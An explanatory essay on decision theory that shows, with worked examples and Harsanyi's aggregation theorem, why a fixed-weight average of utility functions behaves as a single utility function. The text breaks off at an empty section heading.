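# Why a weighted average of utility functions is a single utility function, and what goes wrong when the weights depend on the initial state of the world

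## Utility functions, lotteries and weights

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent can rank risky options by their probability-weighted average. The standard theory gives an agent one utility function, but people often have to serve several. A trustee may spend one fund on behalf of two heirs who want different things, or a donor may half believe two moral theories and be unable to satisfy both. The natural proposal is to give each utility function a weight and pick the option with the highest weighted average.

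An agent that maximizes a weighted average of several utility functions ranks options just as an agent with a single utility function would, provided the weights never change. It is therefore no more inclined to compromise. This equivalence can fail when the weights change with the state of the world. Explaining why requires some standard tools from decision theory and welfare economics, most of which date from the 1940s and 1950s.

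### Lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, full enough to include everything that matters to the agent. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Every option counts as a lottery, even a sure thing, which simply has all its probability on one outcome. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility under a utility function u is

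EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

with an integral in place of the sum where the outcomes form a continuum. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk with a 60 per cent chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5 for her, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is a lottery with expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it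 has only 4, so she should leave it at home.

So a utility function has to carry more information than an order. The middle outcome is halfway from worst to best in the first version and only a third of the way in the second. With a 40 per cent chance of dry weather, that difference is enough to change the decision.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these distances from an agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff has to rise to three quarters before she is indifferent between the two options, Bangkok lies three quarters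 of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, it has utility 3/4.

This assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four axioms, which are conditions on preferences. In the list below, to "weakly prefer" a lottery is to like it at least as much as the alternative.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
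- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers L to M and M to N, she weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if she weakly prefers L to M and M to N, there is some mixture of L and N that she likes exactly as much as M.
- Independence: she weakly prefers L to M if and only if she weakly prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N, where N and the proportions are the same in both mixtures and L and M have some positive chance.

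Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. The proof assumes the probabilities are given. *VNM expected utility theory* points out that the proof also assumes the agent doesn't care where the randomness comes from.

Each axiom has its critics. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that anyone must be able to do this. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who prefers A to C, but will also swap A for B and B for C, will pay a little to get from C back to A, and so ends up where she started with less money. Critics of continuity object that no chance of a child's death, however small, is worth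 accepting for a penny. In *Axiomatic treatments of utility from von Neumann & Morgenstern onward*, Smith (2007) has a defender of the axiom reply that a parent who says this once stopped watching the child for 30 milliseconds to pick up a penny.

The independence axiom matters most for averaging because it makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities. It is also the axiom people most often violate. The best-known example, from the French economist Maurice Allais, uses a draw from 100 tickets. A person first chooses between $2,400 on every ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The person then chooses between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 of those 34, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. Many people now choose the $2,500 gamble.

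Yet the two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Under independence, a part common to both options should make no difference, so anyone who takes the sure thing in the first choice should take the 34 tickets in the second. No utility function over sums of money gives both of the popular answers the higher expected utility. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong.

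### Why a weight needs a scale

The numbers for the three holidays were partly arbitrary. We could equally have put Amsterdam at 1, Cardiff at 5 and Bangkok at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The companion article on rivals to expected utility, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares this with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 changes the number but not the temperature.

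This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it becomes a problem when we add two agents' utilities together. Two travellers who agree about every lottery over the three cities may still feel differently about Cardiff. One may love it while the other thinks it only the least bad option, and their preferences would not reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a utility of 10 for Alice no more equals a utility of 10 for Bob than an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. Smith concludes that averaging people's utilities only makes sense once they have all somehow adopted a common scale.

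A weight of one half on Alice's utility function also has no definite meaning until someone fixes the function's unit, because doubling her numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight relative to everyone else's. There are conventions for choosing a unit. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020), for example, adds up utility functions that all run from 0 to 1. But any such convention is an addition to the theory, since the preferences alone do not supply one.

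### Where several utility functions come from

Economists have mostly studied the case where the utility functions belong to different people. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. When Harsanyi wrote it, many economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form, which each person would choose by his or her own ethical judgment. Papers in this tradition usually imagine a social planner whose preferences are the combined preferences.

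One person can also have several utility functions. Amartya Sen suggested that three rankings describe a person better than one: narrow self-interest, self-interest widened by sympathy, and commitments that may conflict with both. The essay *A fungibility theorem* describes someone who cares about her own welfare, her family's welfare, the total and average welfare of everyone, the survival of civilization and the welfare of all mammals, but has no settled way of trading one against another. It suggests treating conflicting moral theories the same way, as functions to combine with weights. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion among AI safety researchers, proposes treating an inconsistent human being as a group of sub-agents, each with its own preferences.

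The weights can also come from uncertainty about what is valuable. The philosopher John Broome reads utility as a measure of how good an outcome objectively is, and on that reading an agent can be unsure which utility function is correct. She then has one function for each hypothesis, and the obvious weight for each function is the probability she gives that hypothesis. The arithmetic is the same as in the other cases. The problem of scales also remains, because two moral theories may not measure value in the same unit.

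The component utility functions are the functions being averaged, whatever their origin, and the aggregate is the resulting function or ranking.

### Two utility functions and three outcomes

Most of what follows needs only a small example with three outcomes, x, y and z, and two component utility functions, u_A and u_B. The functions may belong to two people, A and B, or represent two moral theories. We assume that their scales are already set so that one point of u_A counts as much as one point of u_B.

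| Outcome | u_A | u_B | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| z | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A likes x best and B likes z best, while y is a compromise that both find slightly better than an even chance of x or z. For A, y is as good as a 60 per cent chance of x and a 40 per cent chance of z. For B, it is as good as a 40 per cent chance of x and a 60 per cent chance of z.

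With equal weights, the compromise y has the highest average. Multiplying every number in u_A by ten doesn't change A's preferences, but it changes the equal-weight averages to 50 for x, 33 for y and 5 for z, so A's favourite, x, now ranks first. Restoring the original ranking would require weights of 1/11 on the rescaled u_A and 10/11 on u_B. Adding a constant to u_A doesn't change the ranking under equal weights, because it raises all three averages by the same amount.

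The example also illustrates the most common requirement on an aggregate, the Pareto condition. An aggregate meets this condition if it ranks one option above another whenever every component utility function does. A fair coin toss between x and z has an expected utility of 5 for both A and B, while y has a utility of 6 for both, so any aggregate that meets the condition ranks y above the coin toss. The condition doesn't determine how to rank x against z, because A and B disagree about them.

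The Pareto condition has several versions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses Pareto indifference, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists this separately from strong Pareto, which ranks an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

### Three kinds of weight

Weights can depend on almost anything. In a comment under *A fungibility theorem*, a reader imagines two people who pool their money for a lottery ticket that might win them a koala, a lemur or a macaw. The reader suggests putting their preferences on a common scale and weighting them by how much each person paid, though the weights could instead depend on who has better taste in animals or is better at arm wrestling. Money is a convenient example because people can measure a share of resources, and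 that share changes over time. Suppose that A's weight depends on A's share of all resources, and that B has the rest.

Fixed weights are the same for every option, outcome and starting state. For example, u_A might have a weight of one half no matter who owns what. Outcome-dependent weights vary with how the world turns out, and so with what the agent does. The weight on u_A in each outcome might be proportional to the resources A has in that outcome. Initial-state weights depend on the state of the world when someone sets up the aggregate, and stay constant afterwards, so the weight on u_A might stay proportional to what A owned on that day.

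In symbols, write p(o) for the probability of outcome o under a lottery L. The aggregate value of L is then the sum, over all outcomes, of

p(o) × [w_A·u_A(o) + w_B·u_B(o)]

and the three cases differ only in what w_A and w_B are. Fixed weights are plain numbers. Outcome-dependent weights are functions w_A(o) and w_B(o), which can take a new value for each o in the sum. Initial-state weights are functions w_A(s₀) and w_B(s₀) of the starting state s₀, and since s₀ is the same for every term they act as plain numbers within any one sum.

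Suppose A owns 70 per cent of the resources at the start and would own 20 per cent if z came about. With fixed weights of one half each, the aggregate utility of z is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. With outcome-dependent weights it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and with initial-state weights it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.

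## Why a fixed-weight average is a single utility function

An agent with several utility functions and fixed weights can value a lottery in two ways. It can calculate the expected utility under each function and then take the weighted average of the results, or it can first combine the functions into one by taking their weighted average at each outcome, and then calculate the expected utility of that function. Except in some infinite cases, the two methods give the same value because they add the same products in a different order. The second method uses only one utility function, so an agent that uses the first method also behaves as if it had only one.

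### The derivation

Let the component utility functions be u₁, …, uₖ and their weights w₁, …, wₖ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Write p(o) for the probability of outcome o under a lottery L, and V(L) for the weighted average of L's expected utilities. By definition,

V(L) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₒ p(o)uᵢ(o)]

The weight wᵢ is the same for every outcome, so it can move inside the inner sum, just as 3 × (4 + 5) equals 3 × 4 + 3 × 5:

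V(L) = Σᵢ Σₒ wᵢp(o)uᵢ(o)

We can picture these products as a table with a row for each utility function and a column for each outcome. Adding up the rows first gives the same total as adding up the columns first:

V(L) = Σₒ Σᵢ wᵢp(o)uᵢ(o)

Every product in the column for outcome o contains p(o), which does not depend on i, so it can move out in front:

V(L) = Σₒ p(o) [Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(o)]

The bracket now contains no probabilities. It is a single number for each outcome, which we can call U(o). The function U = w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ is therefore a utility function like any other, and the last line is its expected utility.

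When the outcomes form a continuum, integrals replace the sums over outcomes:

Σᵢ wᵢ ∫uᵢ dp = Σᵢ ∫wᵢuᵢ dp = ∫(Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ) dp = ∫U dp

The first step moves a constant inside an integral. The second replaces a finite sum of integrals with the integral of the sum, which is valid as long as each integral is finite. These two properties make up the linearity of the integral.

The same U works for every lottery because a lottery affects the calculation only through its probabilities. V and the expected value of U therefore rank all lotteries in the same order, including ties, so the same options in any menu are best under both. This also holds for a long series of decisions. *A fungibility theorem* treats a complete plan for how to act after any series of observations as one option, and each plan is a lottery over whole histories of the world.

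Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains software to pursue several rewards at once, use the same exchange. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) note in *AETDICE* that a linear weighting commutes with the expectation, so the software can learn from one combined reward. They also prove this for curved components, such as the logarithm of a total reward. Only the averaging has to be linear, so the derivation still works if A's utility function flattens out as A gets richer.

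If we multiply the components instead of averaging them, the result can depend on whether we take expectations before or after multiplying. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example in which one action leads with equal probability to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) per period, and another leads to (1, 1) for certain. If we take expectations first, the gamble is worth 1.5 on each objective, so its product is 2.25, compared with 1 for the safe action. If we multiply first, the gamble is worth 0 whichever outcome occurs, so the safe action is better. An equally weighted average gives the gamble 1.5 and the safe action 1 in either order.

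### Two worked examples

The table below shows how the combined function depends on the weights in the example with outcomes x, y and z. The last column gives the expected utility of a fair coin toss between x and z.

| | x | y | z | Coin toss between x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| u_B | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| U with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| U with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

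The agent chooses y with equal weights and x with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the coin toss, we can take the expectation and the weighted average in either order. If we take expectations first, the toss is worth 5 to A and 5 to B, so its average is 5 under any weights. If we average the utilities first, equal weights give 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, and the unequal weights give 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

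More generally, if A's weight is w, then U(x) = 10w, U(y) = 6 and U(z) = 10(1 − w). The agent chooses x when w is above 0.6, z when w is below 0.4, and the compromise y in between. It chooses y in that range because A and B both value y highly enough, not because averaging itself favors compromise. If y were worth only 4 to each of them, an agent that weights them equally would prefer either x or z, each with a utility of 5.

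The commenter on *A fungibility theorem* who imagined two people buying a lottery ticket for an animal gives a case with more realistic lotteries. The possible prizes are a koala, a lemur, a macaw and nothing. The first person's utilities for them are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the second's are 2, 4, 0 and 1, so the second would rather have nothing than a macaw. If the weights are 1 and 1, the combined utilities are 5, 6, 1 and 1. There are three tickets on sale:

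| Ticket | Chances (koala, lemur, macaw, nothing) | First person | Second person | Sum | Expected value of combined utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| b | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0.76 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| c | 0, 0.30, 0.04, 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The last two columns agree, and the pair should buy ticket c. The first person prefers b to c by 0.02, while the second prefers c to b by 0.62, so b would rank above c only if the first person's weight were more than 31 times the second's. Ticket a can never beat c with positive weights, because both people prefer c. The weights here add up to 2, but halving them would halve every total without changing the ranking.

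### What the derivation assumes

The weights must be the same for every option and every outcome. Suppose instead that the agent judges each option only by the component with the lower expected utility, so its weights depend on the option. In the example, x scores 0 because of B and z scores 0 because of A, but a coin toss between them scores 5. No single utility function over outcomes can reproduce this, since a lottery between two outcomes with utility 0 must have expected utility 0. Weights that vary with the outcome or with the initial state of the world raise separate problems.

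A weighted average of utility functions is a single utility function even if some of the weights are negative. But an agent that put a negative weight on B's utility would violate the Pareto condition, because it would prefer outcomes that are worse for B when everyone else's utility is unchanged.

The components must also use the same probabilities, because otherwise there is no common p(o) to factor out. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, B is 90 per cent sure that it won't, and an option leads to x if it rains and z if it doesn't. Each gives the option an expected utility of 9, so the average is 9, even though U is 5 for both outcomes. To analyse such disagreements, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which people have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities.

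Finally, the expected utilities have to be finite. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let outcome n be that this takes n tosses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. If u_A(n) = 2ⁿ, each outcome adds 1 to A's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If u_B(n) = −2ⁿ, B's expected utility is minus infinity. With equal weights, the average of the two expected utilities would be half of infinity minus half of infinity, which is undefined. But U is 0 for every outcome, so its expected value is 0, and we can rank the lottery using U but not using the average of the expected utilities.

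This can't happen with finitely many outcomes, or when every utility function has an upper and a lower limit. *A fungibility theorem* rules it out by assuming that all expected values are finite.

### Infinitely many utility functions

Someone who is unsure what is valuable may have a continuum of hypotheses about it, and economists sometimes treat a large population as a continuum of people. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), for instance, labels each person with a number between 0 and 1. It draws on Zhou's 1997 extension of Harsanyi's theorem to infinite populations. Harsanyi's theorem goes in the opposite direction from the argument here, deriving a weighted sum from conditions on preferences.

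With a continuum of components, the sum over i becomes an integral too. If w now stands for the distribution of weight over the components, the collapse requires that

∫(∫uᵢ(o) dp) dw = ∫(∫uᵢ(o) dw) dp

On the left, the agent works out each expected utility and then averages. On the right, it averages the functions into U and then takes one expectation. Fubini's theorem, which the Italian mathematician Guido Fubini proved in 1907, gives a condition under which the two sides are equal. Replace every utility by its absolute value, so that gains and losses can't cancel, and work out the double integral. If the result is finite, the order of integration makes no difference. (The theorem also requires u to be measurable as a function of i and o together, a technical condition that ordinary examples satisfy.)

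The condition holds whenever all the utilities lie between the same two bounds. For example, if they all lie between 0 and 1, the double integral is at most 1, because the probabilities and the weights each add up to 1.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a case of this kind, in which software must make a decision for a user whose tastes are only partly known. There are finitely many outcomes, her utility for each lies between 0 and 1, and the software has a probability density over all such utility functions. Since expected utility is linear in the utilities, the software needs only the mean utility of each outcome from this density to find the best decision. If her utility for some outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the software should choose as if that utility were 0.5.

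A fixed-weight average is a single utility function U whatever scales one chooses for the component functions, but the choice affects which U the agent maximizes. Boutilier notes this problem of scales in a footnote. In a later paper, Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity that such software maximizes "expected expected utility" and warns that the software's decisions depend on how one represents each utility function. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* makes a similar point about moral theories.

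### When the order of averaging matters

If the utilities have no common limit, the two sides of the equation can both be finite and still differ. Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ. There are also infinitely many utility functions, and uᵢ has weight 1/2ⁱ. Each function is positive for one outcome, negative for the next and zero for all the others:

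| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 16 | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| u₃ | 0 | 0 | 64 | −128 | 0 |
| u₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 0 |
| U | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever. For example, u₄ is −512 for outcome 5. The expected utility of u₁ is ½ × 4 − ¼ × 8 = 0. The gain and loss also cancel for every other function, so the weighted average of the expected utilities is 0.

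We now average the functions before taking expectations. For outcome 2, u₁ contributes ½ × (−8) = −4 and u₂ contributes ¼ × 16 = 4, so U is 0. The two terms also cancel for every later outcome. For outcome 1, only u₁ contributes, so U is ½ × 4 = 2. Since outcome 1 has probability ½, the expected value of U is 1.

This difference can change a decision. Suppose there is also a safe option worth ½ under every utility function. An agent that takes expectations first values the lottery at 0, so it prefers the safe option, while an agent that uses U values the lottery at 1 and prefers the lottery. Each function in the list is bounded and has a finite expected utility, but the bounds grow so fast that each function contributes 2 to the double sum of absolute values. Since the list is infinite, that sum is infinite and Fubini's condition fails.

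With infinitely many people, adding up utilities may not be enough. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) instead combines individual utilities with a linear map that, in general, does more than add them up. The map reduces to ordinary addition in some important cases, such as when each gamble gives only finitely many people any chance of existing.

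### What the agent's choices can reveal

When there are finitely many components with finite expectations, the average collapses into a single utility function U in the following sense. An observer who offered the agent every possible pair of lotteries and recorded every choice could work out U, apart from its zero point and unit, but could never tell whether the agent had started from several utility functions or just one.

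The observer couldn't identify the components even after learning that there were two of them with equal weights. Each of these pairs gives U = (5, 6, 5) for x, y and z:

| First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|
| (10, 6, 0) | (0, 6, 10) |
| (9, 6, 1) | (1, 6, 9) |
| (5, 6, 5) | (5, 6, 5) |
| (10, 2, 0) | (0, 10, 10) |

The agent chooses y in every case, but for different reasons. In the first two rows, y is a compromise between opposed interests. In the third, there is no conflict. In the last row, y is nearly the worst outcome for one person and tied for best for the other, so choosing it is closer to taking sides. Infinitely many other pairs give the same U, because with equal weights we can add any function to one component and subtract it from the other.

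The observer could not recover the weights either. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations* points out that one can absorb the weights into the utility functions and get a plain sum. An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on u_A and u_B has the same U as one that adds the utility functions (8, 4.8, 0) and (0, 1.2, 2).

The weights are meaningful to someone who already knows the component utility functions. *A fungibility theorem* describes the ratio between two weights as a price. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent will give up one point of u_A for more than four points of u_B in any choice.

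Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent that learns its values need not store the individual utility functions as long as it can calculate or estimate their weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that a weighted linear combination of rewards has no advantage over a single reward.

All this assumes that the weights are fixed. Suppose someone gives u_A and u_B equal weight because she is unsure which is correct, and she can ask an expert who knows. If she doesn't ask, she chooses y and expects 6. If she asks, she chooses x or z according to the answer and gets 10 either way, so the answer is worth up to 4 points to her. An agent whose utility function is (5, 6, 5) would gain nothing from the answer. The two cases differ because the answer changes her weights from one half each to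 1 for the correct function and 0 for the other. Boutilier's software calculates the value of asking its user a question in this way, which requires the whole distribution over utility functions as well as the mean.

### Is the result trivial?

Any agent's behaviour can be described as maximizing a single utility function, so it might seem unremarkable that this agent maximizes one. If outcomes are described in enough detail to include what an agent did, the agent maximizes the function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else. This is true even of an agent that only twitches. Armstrong accepts that, formally, any decision-making agent maximizes some utility function, though perhaps a very complicated one.

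Chu and Halpern (2003), in *Great Expectations. Part I*, prove a very general version of this claim. They generalize expected utility by replacing probabilities with degrees of plausibility, which may be as vague as "likely" and "unlikely", and by allowing utilities that are not numbers. They also replace addition and multiplication with other operations, and they don't require the relation that compares the results to be transitive. They show that any preferences, even circular or incomplete ones, can then be represented as maximizing generalized expected utility. They accept that such a permissive theory can't guide choices, and regard it as a framework for studying narrower theories. Within this framework, conditions on an agent's preferences correspond to restrictions on the representation, and Chu and Halpern work out the restriction that matches each of Savage's axioms.

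So whether it is informative to say that an agent maximizes a function depends on which functions we allow. To make a twitching agent count as a maximizer, we choose the function after the agent twitches and describe the outcomes to fit. When we collapse a weighted average into a single utility function U, we instead settle the outcomes and the component utilities before the agent chooses anything. The probabilities are ordinary ones, and U has to be a function of those same outcomes.

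An agent with a single utility function can never prefer a coin toss between outcomes x and z to each of them, because the toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities, which can't exceed the larger one. Some other agents do prefer to randomize, such as one in Kim and colleagues' examples that adds the logarithms of two expected rewards. It scores log 25 by choosing at random between two actions that each favour one of the rewards, but at most log 16 with any single action. Anyone who saw it strictly prefer the random choice could conclude that it was not averaging with fixed weights.

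Knowing the components narrows the possible rankings further. With u_A and u_B from the main example, no fixed weights could make the agent rank y last, because U(x) and U(z) would both have to be above 6, and they always add up to 10.

A defender of the objection could accommodate the agent that prefers the coin toss by counting "x after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "x". Sometimes this is the right description, since people do care about fair procedures. But then A and B must each assign utilities to the new outcomes too. The derivation then applies to the longer list of outcomes, so the agent still can't prefer a lottery over them to every outcome the lottery might produce.

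## Harsanyi's theorem and the cost of other averages

A fixed-weight average of utility functions is itself a single utility function. To avoid this, one could combine the functions in another way, such as by multiplying them. But by Harsanyi's theorem, an aggregate that is not a weighted sum must either violate the axioms of expected utility theory or rank some lottery above another even though every component function gives the two equal expected utility.

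### The theorem

Harsanyi first presented the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that k components have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the utility functions u₁, …, uₖ represent them. Suppose also that the aggregate's preferences satisfy the same axioms, with utility function U. Finally, suppose that Pareto indifference holds, so the aggregate is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₖ and b such that, for every outcome o,

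U(o) = a₁u₁(o) + … + aₖuₖ(o) + b

The constant b does not affect the ranking. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states the theorem for every choice of scale, so if we double A's utilities, the theorem still holds with half the weight on A.

The assumptions require only that the aggregate satisfy the same expected-utility axioms as its components and be indifferent between two options whenever all its components are. They do not require utilities to be added or averaged.

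Harsanyi tacitly assumed in his proof that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) reports that Domotor and Border later showed that the theorem doesn't need this assumption.

### Why Pareto indifference forces a sum

To see the theorem at work, we need to add a fourth outcome, v, to the example with A and B:

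| | x | y | z | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| u_B | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

An even lottery between x and z has an expected utility of 5 for both A and B, and so does an even lottery between y and v. Pareto indifference therefore requires the aggregate to be indifferent between these lotteries, which means U(x) + U(z) = U(y) + U(v). The equal-weight average (5, 6, 5, 4) satisfies this equation, since both sides are 10, and so does every other weighted sum. The function (0, 6, 0, 4) does not, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 10.

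The general proof looks for a pair of lotteries like this one. With finitely many outcomes, we can treat each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. Let **1** be the vector whose entries are all 1, and suppose that U is not a combination of u₁, …, uₖ and **1**. Then U lies outside the subspace that these vectors span. If we subtract from U its projection onto that subspace, the remainder d is not zero, and it is perpendicular to everything in the subspace:

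d·uᵢ = 0 for every i,  d·**1** = 0,  d·U > 0

Let p be the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, and let q = p + εd, where ε is positive but small enough that no probability becomes negative. The entries of d add up to 0, so the probabilities in q still add up to 1. Moving from p to q changes the expected utility of component i by ε(d·uᵢ), which is 0, so p and q have the same expected utility under every component. But the move raises the expected value of U by ε(d·U), so q ranks above p under the aggregate. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so U must be a combination of the other vectors.

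For the function (0, 6, 0, 4), the remainder d is (−2.5, 2.5, −2.5, 2.5), which shifts probability from x and z to y and v. With only the original three outcomes, there would be no such d, because u_A, u_B and **1** span every vector with three entries. Any U would then be a weighted sum of u_A and u_B plus a constant, though perhaps with negative weights. The theorem only restricts the aggregate when there are enough outcomes for A and B to both be indifferent between the same two different lotteries.

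*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose a coconut is the worst fruit for both Ann and Bob. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each gives Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so the lotteries must be equally good overall.

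If we set the value of two coconuts at 0, then giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone. Ann's prospects don't depend on whether Bob is lucky at the same time as she is, and an aggregate that respects this has to be additive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the additive structure comes mainly from the laws of probability, through expected utility theory.

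### The signs and sizes of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. An aggregate with U = u_A − u_B satisfies it, even though this aggregate wants B to do badly. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists the stronger conditions that rule this out:

| Condition on the aggregate | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: it is indifferent whenever every component is | Any sign |
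| Semistrong Pareto: it weakly prefers a lottery whenever every component does | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto: it also strictly prefers the lottery if at least one component does | Positive |

We can check this with a pair of lotteries that matters only to A. B is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of x and a 60 per cent chance of z, while A values y at 6 and the lottery at 4. The aggregate utility of y therefore exceeds that of the lottery by twice A's weight. If that weight were negative, the aggregate would rank the lottery above y, violating semistrong Pareto. If it were zero, the aggregate would rank them equally, violating strong Pareto.

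The ordinary Pareto condition, which applies only when every component strictly prefers the same option, is sometimes too weak to guarantee a weighted sum. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, cites an example from the economist John Weymark. One person wants the first of three outcomes to be as likely as possible, and another wants it to be as unlikely as possible. They never both prefer one lottery to another, so the Pareto condition never applies. The aggregate can therefore rank lotteries solely by the probability of the third outcome without violating the condition, and no weighted sum of the two utility functions represents that ranking.

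This problem disappears if there are lotteries r and s such that every component prefers r to s. Suppose the aggregate preferred p to q while every component was indifferent between them. We could mix a small chance of s into p and the same chance of r into q. Every component would then prefer the second mixture, but the aggregate would still prefer the first if the chance was small enough. The Pareto condition forbids this, so Pareto indifference must hold. In the four-outcome example, A and B both prefer y to v, so y and v can serve as r and s.

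The weights are unique up to a common factor if each person has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe a case where this condition fails because a third person's utility is the sum of the first two people's. Giving each of the three a weight of 1 produces the utility function u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which equals 2u₁ + 2u₂ and also 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃. The third person's weight is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how we write the same function. Strong Pareto holds, but it only guarantees that the function can be written with positive weights.

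The theorem also takes one set of preferences as given. Sen objected that the weights might therefore depend on the utility functions themselves. A planner could give A a weight of 0.8 if A likes x best and 0.3 if A likes z best, and satisfy every condition of the theorem in both cases. In reply, d'Aspremont and Mongin consider many possible utility functions for each person. They require the planner's ranking of two options to depend only on the utility numbers that people assign to them, which makes the weights the same for all of these utility functions. If swapping people's numbers also makes no difference to the ranking, the weights must be equal.

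But the argument for equal weights has to treat one person's utilities as comparable with another's. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that, for a ranking of lists of utilities, independence is equivalent to a condition of this kind, namely that the ranking doesn't change when we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive factor and add a possibly different constant to each person's. These changes preserve comparisons between one person's gain and another's loss.

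### Points on the Pareto frontier

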